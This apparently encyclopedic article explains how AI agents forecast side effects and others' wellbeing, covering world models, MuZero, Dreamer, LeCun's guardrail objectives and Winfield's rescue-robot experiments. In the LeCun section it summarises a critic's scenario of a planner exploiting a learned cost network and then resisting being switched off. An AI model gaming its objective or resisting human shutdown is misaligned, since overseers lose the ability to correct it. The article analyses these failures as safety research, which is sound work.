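# How Agents Predict Others' Wellbeing and Side Effects Before Acting

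## What it means for an agent to imagine before it acts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions that affect it, such as a robot or a program that plays a game or operates a computer. Some agents estimate an action's outcome before taking it. A smaller group scores that imagined outcome by its effects on people and the surroundings, as well as by how far it advances the agent's own task. Work on this smaller group draws on robotics, the psychology of how people imagine the future, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions.

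A robot is told to cross a room as fast as it can. The direct path takes six steps, but a vase stands in the way. Going around the vase takes eight steps and passes right behind a person who is holding a cup of hot tea and getting ready to leave. If the robot compares only the lengths of the paths, it will take the direct one and break the vase. Predicting how each path would affect the vase and the person gives it a reason to go around, and perhaps to wait a moment first.

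### Rewards and values

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard definition, which has five components:

- A set of states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment: where the robot, the person and the vase are, and whether the vase is in one piece.
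- A set of actions, such as a step to the left.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. What happened earlier makes no further difference, and this is what "Markov" means.
- A reward function. The reward is the number that the agent receives at each step and that its designers build it to accumulate.
- A discount factor, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

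A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The value of a state *s* under a policy is the average total reward an agent gets by starting in *s* and following the policy, where the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. The average is over all the ways things might turn out. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same average when the agent takes action *a* first and then follows the policy. An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

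In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simulated agent a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.01 for every step. Without discounting, the agent's direct path earns 0.94 and the way round earns 0.92. A discount factor of 0.99 widens the gap from 0.02 to about 0.04. Either gap is tiny, but it is enough to make the agent choose the direct path, because nothing else in the reward separates the two.

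### World models and the planning loop

An agent's world model predicts what follows from an action. Engineers can program it by hand, for example as a physics simulator, or the agent can learn it from experience. The model takes a state and an action and returns the next state and reward. If several outcomes are possible, it returns either all of them with their probabilities or one drawn at random. The agent can predict further steps without acting by feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon.

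Planning with a world model is a loop:

1. The agent reads the current state from its sensors.
2. It proposes candidate actions, or sequences of actions. For the robot these might be the direct path, the way round, and standing still.
3. It runs the world model forward on each candidate.
4. It scores each predicted outcome.
5. It carries out the first action of the best candidate, observes what really happened, and starts again.

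Replanning after every step lets the agent correct a wrong prediction, but it can't repair a vase the agent has already broken. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. With four possible moves at each step, there are 65,536 different sequences of eight steps, so practical planners try only some of them, or stop early and use a stored estimate of the value of later steps. Without a good estimate, an agent that looks only two steps ahead will judge the direct path harmless even if it would break a vase four steps away.

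Ordinary model-based planning runs this same loop and scores the outcomes by the agent's own objective alone.

An agent can also estimate consequences without rollouts. Q-learning, a common algorithm, learns Q-values directly from experience and never learns the transition function. Tong and colleagues build what they call "self-imagination" from learned Q-values. In this wide sense, imagination covers any internal estimate of what an action would lead to. With a rollout, one can check whether the vase is still standing in the predicted room, but a Q-value compresses the whole future into one number. The vase affects that number only if it affected the rewards from which the agent learned.

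### The small-scale model

The idea of imagining before acting is much older than AI. *What are mental models?* recounts that in 1896 Charles Sanders Peirce described reasoning as forming a diagram of a state of affairs and experimenting on it mentally. The version closest to present-day world models comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who divided prediction into three steps in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943): translate an external process into symbols, work on the symbols to arrive at other symbols, and translate the result back into events. Machines could already do this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations in the same way and so gave the height of the water at any moment. Engineers tested the design of the liner *Queen Mary* on a model in a tank because the model was cheaper than the ship.

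Craik hypothesized that brains do the same. If an organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world *and of its own possible actions*, it can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise. He also pointed out that any working model is an analogy that differs from the thing it imitates and so is "bound somewhere to break down", which is true of every world model since.

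*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) applies the idea to robots that simulate their next actions, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of imaginary creatures. "Skinnerian" creatures learn by physically trying different actions and repeating the ones that work, so a Skinnerian robot would learn that vases are fragile by breaking one. "Popperian" creatures first test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones.

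There is decent evidence that people imagine scenes using many of the same processes that they use for remembering. In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving described a patient with severe amnesia who could not recall any events from his own past or imagine any in his future. *The history of episodic memory* treats this case as the start of research on "mental time travel". In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering personal events, to imagine ten scenes such as a beach or a museum. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5, compared with 45.1 for ten matched controls, and their scenes were disconnected fragments.

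Five patients is a small group, and one of them did as well as the controls. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, report that a later study found the same deficit in seven new patients. They also report that the exceptional patient's remaining hippocampal tissue was active while he imagined. Some people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life can, they add, construct scenes, apparently with effort and from general knowledge. So personal memories may not be the only material people can use to imagine a scene.

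Imagining *other people's* experiences seems to be a partly separate ability. Amnesic patients pass the standard tests of whether someone can work out what another person believes or feels. In *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, Rabin, Carson and colleagues (2013) showed photographs to a young woman whose hippocampus was about half the normal size and asked her to describe what the people in them were thinking and feeling. She went beyond what was visible as much as 18 controls did when the photographs showed strangers, but much less than the controls did when they showed friends and relatives. The study tested only one person with this impairment, but the result fits the idea that people draw on shared memories for those they know and on general knowledge for strangers.

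*Morality across time* cites earlier experiments suggesting that picturing a helpful act also strengthens people's intention to help. An artificial agent doesn't get this effect automatically, because a prediction changes its choice only by changing the score.

### Why the reward leaves things out

The robot's score covered arrival and speed. Its designer presumably also wanted the vase intact, and could add a penalty for breaking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why this solves only a small part of the problem. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption in advance. An objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else a weight of zero, so an agent that optimises it may cause major damage elsewhere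 for a very small gain on the task, such as the gain of 0.02 above.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its objective neither specifies nor measures. Amodei and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the difficulty with side effects is related to the frame problem, an old obstacle in AI. To describe an action formally, one has to state what it changes and also account for the far larger set of things it leaves unchanged.

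In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent has to get past a box to reach a goal, and its reward depends only on getting there. The researchers measure side effects with a second score, which subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot undo those positions. An agent can therefore earn a perfect reward and do badly on the score its designers care about.

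Amodei and colleagues prefer a general remedy for side effects to leaving the problem to the designer of each task. They argue that knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot's job is cleaning or painting, so a remedy for one task might carry over to others. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a home or office tends to reflect what people want and a stray change is likely to disturb it. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it cannot settle whether a particular change is bad.

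### Other people in the imagined outcome

Whether a side effect is harmful depends on whom it affects. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others' interests, and note that nobody needs protection from a side effect that everyone likes. An agent can also harm someone without damaging anything. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. Nothing breaks, but the other agents cannot finish their work.

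No sensor measures wellbeing directly, so the agent needs a wellbeing proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for how well off someone is. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the other party's expected future reward, which is the value function from above computed with that party's rewards. Another possible proxy is the range of options the person still has.

To fill in such a proxy for a human being, an agent needs some theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The robot needs it both to predict what the person will do (has she noticed the robot, and will she step backwards?) and to estimate how bad it would be for her if hot tea spilled in her lap. One way to make the second estimate is perspective-taking, in which the agent evaluates the other's situation as if it were in their place, using values it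 has already learned for itself, as Tong and colleagues' agent does. This saves building a separate model of the other person, and it works to the extent that the two are alike. For example, a wheeled robot that puts itself in the place of a barefoot person will not recognise broken glass on the floor as a danger.

### Four parts

An agent of this kind has four parts: the prediction, the measure of side effects, the estimate of others' wellbeing, and the rule that weighs these against the task. In the simplest case the rule is a sum:

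$$\text{score}(a)=Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)-\beta\,D(s,a)+\alpha\,W(s,a)$$

Here *D* is the size of the predicted side effects, *W* is the predicted change in other people's wellbeing, and the designer sets the weights β and α. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call their weights "caring coefficients", and their formula has no separate term for side effects. Their agent ignores everyone else if the weight on others is zero, and ignores its own task if the weight on its own reward is zero.

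Suppose a broken vase counts as *D* = 1 and spilled tea as *W* = −1, and the person will be gone in three steps. The direct path scores 0.94 − β. Going round at once, and bumping into her, scores 0.92 − α. Waiting three steps and then going round scores 0.89, with no deductions. The robot therefore waits if β is above 0.05 and α is above 0.03. If β is only 0.01, it drives through the vase as before, even though it has predicted the breakage correctly. If the world model predicts that she will stay there indefinitely, waiting scores 0.89 − α. This is worse than going round at once whatever the weights are, so the robot never picks the one plan that would have avoided both breaking the vase and spilling the tea.

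## How this differs from ordinary model-based planning

When the robot's weight on side effects was too low, it broke the vase even though it had correctly predicted the breakage. An ordinary model-based planner has no such weight, so better prediction does very little to make it avoid side effects.

### A perfect model and a broken vase

Take a smaller room, again with a reward of 1 for the goal and a cost of 0.01 per step. The route takes four steps if the agent knocks over the vase and six if it goes around. The world model is perfect, so every rollout matches what would really happen, down to where the pieces land. The planner compares two numbers:

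- Through the vase: 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96
- Around the vase: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94

The agent breaks the vase. The predicted outcome includes the shards, but the score does not depend on them. If the designer adds a penalty β for breaking the vase, the direct route scores 0.96 − β, and the agent goes around when β is above 0.02.

Better foresight can make things worse. Suppose the planner starts with a cruder model in which the vase is as immovable as a wall. Every plan that goes through the vase fails, so the agent goes around it. Once the model correctly predicts that the vase will topple, the four-step route becomes available, and the agent takes it and knocks the vase over.

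An ordinary planner does protect things that its task depends on. If the shards would slow the agent's wheels and add three steps, the direct route would score 0.93, so the agent would take the route around the vase, which scores 0.94. With tougher tyres that the shards didn't slow, it would take the direct route and break the vase.

The accuracy of the model's predictions about side effects starts to matter once there is a penalty for them. Suppose β is 0.1 and the vase is certain to break, but the model predicts only a 10% chance. The expected penalty is then 0.01, so the direct route appears to score 0.95 and the agent takes it. With the correct probability, the route would have scored 0.86.

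Experiments with language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools or in simulated homes, fit this picture fairly well. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four such agents forecasts of the risks of their actions. In one setting the agents were free to ignore the forecasts, and in another a gate blocked any action with a bad forecast until the agent revised it. On a test of digital office work, the optional forecasts lowered a 100-point safety score for two agents, by 3.4 and 1.9 points, and raised it for the other two, by 0.6 and 2.6. The gate raised the score for all four, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, though three of them completed less of their work. On household tasks, the gate increased the share of tasks confirmed to be both successful and safe for only one of the four agents. Letting a forecast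 block an action seems to help more than merely supplying the forecast, but not in every setting.

### What a learned model may leave out

A learned model may not even contain the vase, as the perfect model did. Engineers train a model by reducing a loss, a measure of its errors, and the choice of loss determines what the model has to represent.

One option is to penalise every error in predicting the next state or observation. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes a limited model on details the planner will never use. Their alternative starts from the basic update in value-based planning, the Bellman operator:

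$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

Here *v* is any guess at how much each state is worth. To update the guess for state *s*, the planner lets the policy π choose an action *A*, then averages the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state *S′*. Repeating this update many times gives the true value of the policy. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of functions *v* if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

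Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with a small child and a gate at the top of the stairs. When the robot pushes through the gate, it stays open 90% of the time and swings shut 10% of the time. The landing is equally dirty either way, so the next state is worth 0.95 to the cleaning task in both cases. A model in which the gate always swings shut is therefore value equivalent for cleaning, because it gives the same update as the true model, even though it is wrong about the gate 90% of the time.

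A second function, the child's safety, is 1 if the gate is shut and 0 if it is open. Before discounting, its true average is 0.1, but the model's is 1. With this function included, the two models are no longer equivalent, and training on both functions would force the model to predict the gate's state correctly.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general version. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If all policies and all functions count, the set contains either the perfect model alone or nothing, depending on whether the learner is able to represent the perfect model. For known rewards they also bound the size of the set. With |S| states, |A| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, its dimension is at most

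$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A|-mk\bigr)$$

The dimension is roughly the number of separate ways the predicted transitions can be wrong without affecting any update. With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, the bound is 360 for one function, 320 for two and 0 for ten. So adding one function for the child's safety rules out some errors but still allows many others.

Engineers find such models attractive because they make good use of limited capacity. In small test problems, Grimm and colleagues' models led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state, and the advantage was largest when the models were small.

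The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built at the AI company DeepMind. It has three parts:

1. A representation function turns the observation, such as a picture of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
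3. A prediction function estimates, from any hidden state, its value and which actions look promising.

Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures, running 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. It is trained only to match its predicted rewards, values and action choices to better estimates from search and experience, so its hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules of the games. Grimm and colleagues loosely treat MuZero as a case of value equivalence.

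### Why no score can recover what the model merged

A short proof shows one consequence of this freedom to drop details. Let *h* be the function that turns a state into its internal code. Let *s*₁ be the house with the gate shut and the child safe, and let *s*₂ be the same house with the gate open. Suppose *h* gives both states the same code, *z*.

The world model predicts the future from the code and the planned actions alone. Its rollouts from *s*₁ and *s*₂ therefore contain the same codes with the same probabilities. Any score computed from them is some function *F* of *z* and the plan *a*, so

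$$F(h(s_1),a)=F(z,a)=F(h(s_2),a)$$

This holds for every *F*. Raising the penalty for endangering the child would not help, nor would having paediatricians evaluate the codes. The same is true of predicted outcomes. If one plan ends in *s*₁ and another in *s*₂, the agent cannot prefer the first for the child's sake.

A separate camera could check whether the gate is open now, but it can't check the agent's predicted futures, which exist only as codes. The model therefore has to be trained to encode an open gate differently from a closed one. A value-equivalent model may give both states the same code, but it doesn't have to. It might still distinguish them, for instance because an open gate lets in a draught that moves the dust.

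It is hard to tell from outside what information such a model has kept. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the decoded image sometimes lacked the ball. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the ghosts were blurry. The agents still played well. The *Breakout* agent averaged 359 points, compared with 383 without a decoder, and the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent averaged 4,529, compared with 3,733.

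The hidden state probably did contain the ball, in a form that the decoder failed to draw, because an agent can't score well at *Breakout* without tracking it. But a high score is still poor evidence that one could recover the whole scene from the model. It gives no reason to expect the model to have kept an object that doesn't affect the score, such as the gate.

### Models that learn to redraw the scene

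The Dreamer agents take the other approach and learn to reconstruct what they observe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists four versions, published between 2020 and 2025. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe the latest, Dreamer 4, which they trained in stages:

1. One network learns to compress video frames into codes and to restore the frames from the codes, even when parts of the image are hidden.
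2. A second network learns to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions.
3. Small additional networks learn to predict the task's reward and to imitate the actions in recorded play.
4. The policy then practises on imagined rollouts and learns to maximise the predicted reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* purely from recordings, without practising in the game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4's world model also predicted the effects of breaking blocks and using tools much better than earlier world models.

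A model that good would presumably predict the broken vase. Whether the agent cares depends on the quantity that the policy learns to increase, which the textbook writes as

$$V_t^{\lambda}=\hat r_t+\gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1})+\lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $V(z_{t+1})$ is the stored estimate of the next state's value, and λ sets how much the agent relies on the rest of the rollout instead of that estimate. Every term is either task reward or an estimate of future task reward. If the reward counts only diamonds, a rollout where the agent tunnels through somebody's house scores the same as one where it tunnels through bare rock at the same speed. The agent doesn't inspect the decoder's pictures either. In the standard Dreamer design, the decoder is only a training signal, according to *NashDreamer* (2026), which adapts the design to games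 with hidden information.

Reconstruction still has a practical advantage. If the codes contain information about the house, a designer can train another small network to recognise damage to it and add the result to the score, without retraining the world model. A purely value-equivalent model may lack that information.

Training a model to reconstruct images does not guarantee that it will preserve small but important details. Dreamer 4's compression network learns partly from the average squared error over the image. In a 96 by 96 pixel image, the size Guei and colleagues used for Atari, a gate latch of 3 by 3 pixels takes up about a thousandth of the area, so a model could draw the latch wrong every time and hardly raise its loss. Dreamer 4 also uses a measure of how similar two images look to a viewer, but that measure doesn't account for which objects matter to a child either.

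### Is it only planning with a larger reward?

A sceptic could say that "considerate" imagination requires no new idea, because it is just ordinary planning with a better reward. If the reward function accounted for the vase and the child, the same planner would avoid harming either.

Formally, planning that accounts for side effects and other people's wellbeing can be treated as ordinary model-based planning with a different reward. If the designer adds the side effects of each step, *d*, and the change in other people's wellbeing, *w*, to the reward with suitable weights, the agent still uses the same search, rollouts and value functions as one that maximises the task reward alone. The reward in a Markov decision process can include other people's interests, as long as the state contains whatever the reward refers to. It can even include a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.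 *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses an extra reward that depends on two states, the actual one and the one that a default policy would have produced. This becomes an ordinary reward if the state is defined as that pair.

Someone has to decide what the agent should model, what each change is worth to the people it affects, and what to compare the outcome with. The sceptic overlooks these decisions by assuming that *d* and *w* are already available.

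**What to model.** Nobody can list every side effect in advance, and adding a penalty after the agent misbehaves may come too late for a trained agent. If the model represents an open gate and a shut gate as the same state, a new reward term for the gate can't distinguish them, and the designers have to retrain the model too. Reusing the old model is also risky because a new penalty is meant to produce a different policy, and He (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model generalises poorly to policies it did not encounter in training.

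There is also a technical reason to keep the terms separate in training rather than combine them into one larger reward, even if the planner adds them up in the end. Grimm and colleagues show that a model that is right about several functions is also right about every weighted sum of them. But a model that is right about one sum can be wrong about the functions in it. For example, a model trained only on the sum of cleanliness and the child's safety can overestimate one, underestimate the other by the same amount, and still get the total right. If the designer later gives safety twice the weight, the errors no longer cancel.

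A penalty of 0.021 saves the vase in the small room, but the penalty has to exceed 0.3 in a room where the detour takes 30 extra steps. To set one penalty for all rooms, the designer needs to know what the vase is worth to its owner, measured in robot steps. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task. That is sensible in an experiment, but the weight then depends on how hard the task is, not on how much anyone cares about the vase.

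A uniform penalty for irreversible effects ignores how much each effect matters, so it penalizes breaking an egg as much as setting the kitchen on fire. When its actions affect people, the agent also has to use those people's values, which may be quite unlike its own.

Krakovna and colleagues' basic method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If a person in the room is eating a sandwich, the agent has an incentive to take it away, because no future task can use a sandwich that has been eaten. They call this interference, and they prevent it by comparing the result with that of a default policy, so that the agent loses no reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They leave open how to choose the default. Doing nothing is a natural choice for a vacuum cleaner but a dangerous one for a car at full speed on a motorway.

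So the objection is right that considerate agents don't need a new kind of planner. It is a much weaker argument against the view that they pose a distinct problem, because almost all the difficulty is in the two terms that are taken as given in the larger reward.

### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun wants to build AI around this kind of larger objective. His 2022 proposal gives an agent a world model and an "intrinsic cost" module, which rates the current state and predicted future ones. The agent plans its actions to keep this cost low over the long run. Designers can hard-wire basic drives into the module. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his examples, which include feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy".

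In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divides the planner's objective into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, which consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner searches for the sequence of actions that minimises both.

LeCun has kept to this view. According to the news site Crest Africa, he replied in August 2025 to Geoffrey Hinton's argument that AI needs something like maternal instincts, calling it a simplified version of his own idea. He named submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with simpler ones such as "don't run people over". In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design instead of by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A personal blog, *AI Development As Acceleration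 Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), quotes him disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, who prefers AI that predicts without pursuing goals. LeCun says there that a system should have goals and be built so that it must fulfil them and obey its guardrails.

A guardrail can be a term in the plan's score or a constraint that every plan must obey. If it is a term, the task can outweigh it, so the agent may break a vase when the penalty for doing so is too small. A strict constraint rules out any route that breaks the vase, however well that route scores. But if every route breaks something, no plan is permitted, so the designer has to decide what the agent should do in that case.

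"Don't run people over" seems like a good guardrail. The model has to represent bodies and where they are going, but a strict ban removes the need to weigh a collision against other outcomes. Empathy is much harder, and it is the main target of the critical post. According to the post, nobody knows what code to put in the cost module to produce kindness, and LeCun's remarks on the matter amount to a few sentence fragments.

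To have something definite to criticise, the author guesses at an implementation. People rate frames of the robot's video by how well they match LeCun's list, a neural network learns to imitate the ratings, and the designers freeze that network and install it as part of the cost. The author then describes two ways this could go wrong:

- The network might approve of the wrong things. People strapped to beds on an endless heroin drip, who keep thanking the AI for it, could rate very well.
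- The planner looks for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find inputs that the network misjudges. In the author's example, an AI discovers that videos with certain odd textures get extremely high ratings, and then has a reason to stop humans from switching them off.

The post also objects to other drives that LeCun mentions, including hunger, pain and curiosity, because they would give an agent reasons to resist human control.

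The heroin example does not refute guardrails in general, because the author had to guess the design. The point about search is more serious, since it applies to any learned score that a powerful planner tries to maximise. It applies even to the collision rule if that rule uses a learned network to detect people, though a designer can at least test the network against recorded accidents and near misses.

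LeCun's preferred type of world model could also leave out information that a guardrail needs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he argues that a model should learn an abstract representation rather than predict every pixel. The representation should keep as much information as possible while dropping the details that the model cannot predict. Value equivalence instead drops whatever the planner's values do not depend on, so LeCun's approach should be more likely to keep information about vases. But he also remarks that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. If training removes the small movements that show a toddler is about to run, the merged-state proof applies, and no guardrail that reads the representation can react to them. A fixed guardrail also depends on its inputs keeping their meaning, which they may not do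 if the world model continues to learn after the designers freeze the cost function.

### Rollouts and concern for others are separate choices

An agent can run rollouts, score its effects on others, do both, or do neither. MuZero runs rollouts but doesn't score effects on others. Tong and colleagues' agent, which breaks a vat to rescue a child, scores those effects with learned values and runs no rollouts. Winfield's robots do both, using a "consequence engine" that simulates each possible next action and rates the result for the robot and for others nearby. R2D2, the best Atari agent before MuZero, does neither and picks actions by their learned Q-values.

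| | Scores only its own task | Also scores effects on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs rollouts** | MuZero | Winfield's robots with a consequence engine |
| **Runs no rollouts** | R2D2 | Tong and colleagues' agent |

Agents in different rows can perform similarly. Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median Atari score of 2,041% of a human tester's for MuZero and 1,921% for R2D2. MuZero also played Atari well when they cut its search to a single simulation per move, presumably because its policy had already learned what earlier searches found.

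Some systems don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Dreamer 4 uses its rollouts for practice, then acts from the policy it has learned. SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate computers, asks a model directly for the next consequence of an action and a summary of risks that may emerge later. Zhao and colleagues, who copied this method, distinguish it from predicting the future one step at a time. SafePred belongs in the right-hand column, but because it goes straight to the later risks, it doesn't produce a predicted sequence of steps that someone could check.

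## Robots that simulate each action before taking it

Between 2014 and 2018, Winfield and his colleagues tested their consequence engine on small wheeled robots and on humanoids 60 cm tall, with other robots standing in for people. The experiments are now dated, since engineers wrote the simulators by hand and the dangers existed only in software. They are still worth studying in detail because the components are simple enough that one can usually tell why a robot failed.

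### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built the engine as an add-on to an ordinary robot controller. The robot can work without the engine, which runs alongside the controller and repeats this cycle:

1. A tracking system reports the positions of the robot and the other actors. The engine copies the scene into a simulator, which also contains a model of the robot and a duplicate of its control program.
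2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one candidate action while the other actors carry on with what they are doing.
3. An evaluator scores how dangerous the simulated outcome is for each actor.
4. Once the engine has tried every candidate, a set of rules compares the scores and passes the result to the controller, which selects an action.

For a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground, Winfield and colleagues score a safe outcome as 0, a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10.

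| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

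A weighted sum of the two scores would lead to the same choice if each point of danger to the person counted for more than two-thirds of a point of danger to the robot. But the rule doesn't weigh one danger against the other, so it would send the robot into the hole even to reduce the person's danger from 4 to 3.

The first robots to use the engine were e-pucks, which are miniature two-wheeled robots. The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop, at about 600 times real time. The engine started a new cycle every half second, which was long enough to simulate about 300 seconds, or 30 candidate actions for 10 seconds each. Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, still give these as the typical settings. The robot could travel at most a metre in 10 seconds.

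On the real robots, Winfield and colleagues replaced the if-then rule with a weighted sum, which behaves like the rule when the weights are suitable. One term drew the robot towards its goal. A second, stronger term drew it towards anyone in danger and was zero when nobody was in danger.

### Rescues at the hole

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and had a virtual hole 60 cm square. Only the robot with the engine received the hole's position. The robot standing in for a person drove straight towards the hole, though it would swerve to avoid anything close in front of it.

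In the first trial, the robot was alone, with its goal on the far side of the hole. It went around the hole in every run. The second trial added one stand-in. As soon as the simulation showed that the stand-in would reach the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the stand-in's path. This made the stand-in swerve away from the hole in every run, and the robot then continued to its goal.

It succeeded even though the engine's model of the stand-in was crude. The engine predicted that the stand-in would keep its current direction and speed, but real robots don't drive in perfectly straight lines. Because the engine made new predictions from the latest positions every half second, the errors shrank as the two robots came together.

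In the third trial, two stand-ins started at equal distances from the hole. According to Winfield's blog, the robot rescued one stand-in in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs.

In the 14 failures the robot had enough time to save one stand-in, but it started towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. The two rescues had almost equal scores, so a tiny difference in the measured positions could determine which scored higher. Half a second later the engine evaluated everything again, with no record of its previous choice, and the other rescue might now score higher. Most of the successes were due to luck, because the stand-ins never started at exactly the same place and moment. Sometimes the engine detected one danger first, and the robot was already moving towards that stand-in when it detected the other.

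The dithering can be fixed by giving the engine a memory, so that once the robot begins a rescue, it continues until the person is safe or the simulation shows that the rescue will fail. Breaking ties at random would not be enough, because a new random choice every half second would also cause dithering. A commenter on Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already solved this problem in the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

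Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the stand-ins because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule for finishing a rescue, since that rule favours nobody in particular.

### What a proof can guarantee

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove that the engine always follows its priorities. They used model checking, in which software checks whether a given property holds in every possible execution of a program. This requires a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine for a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. Each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

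The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that a human never fell if the robot had registered both that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

One human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Neither human was in danger yet when the robot made that move, so it broke no rule. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot recognize when a currently harmless action will make a later rescue impossible.

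Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without an environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that led to the human falling into the hole only if every other action did too.

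This guarantee covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, and it applies to a program written for the proof, not the one that ran on the e-pucks. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine can follow its priorities and the person can still fall in. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the priorities are too simple. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot to pass slightly too close to someone if this saves it from destruction, but the engine cannot represent that exception.

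### A crowded corridor

Prediction is harder in a crowd, where people react to the walls and to each other as well as to the robot. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) had an e-puck robot travel two metres along a corridor among five others that moved at random. They counted the robot as unsafe whenever another robot was within 22 cm of it. The engine penalised actions with a predicted unsafe moment so heavily that the robot almost never chose them.

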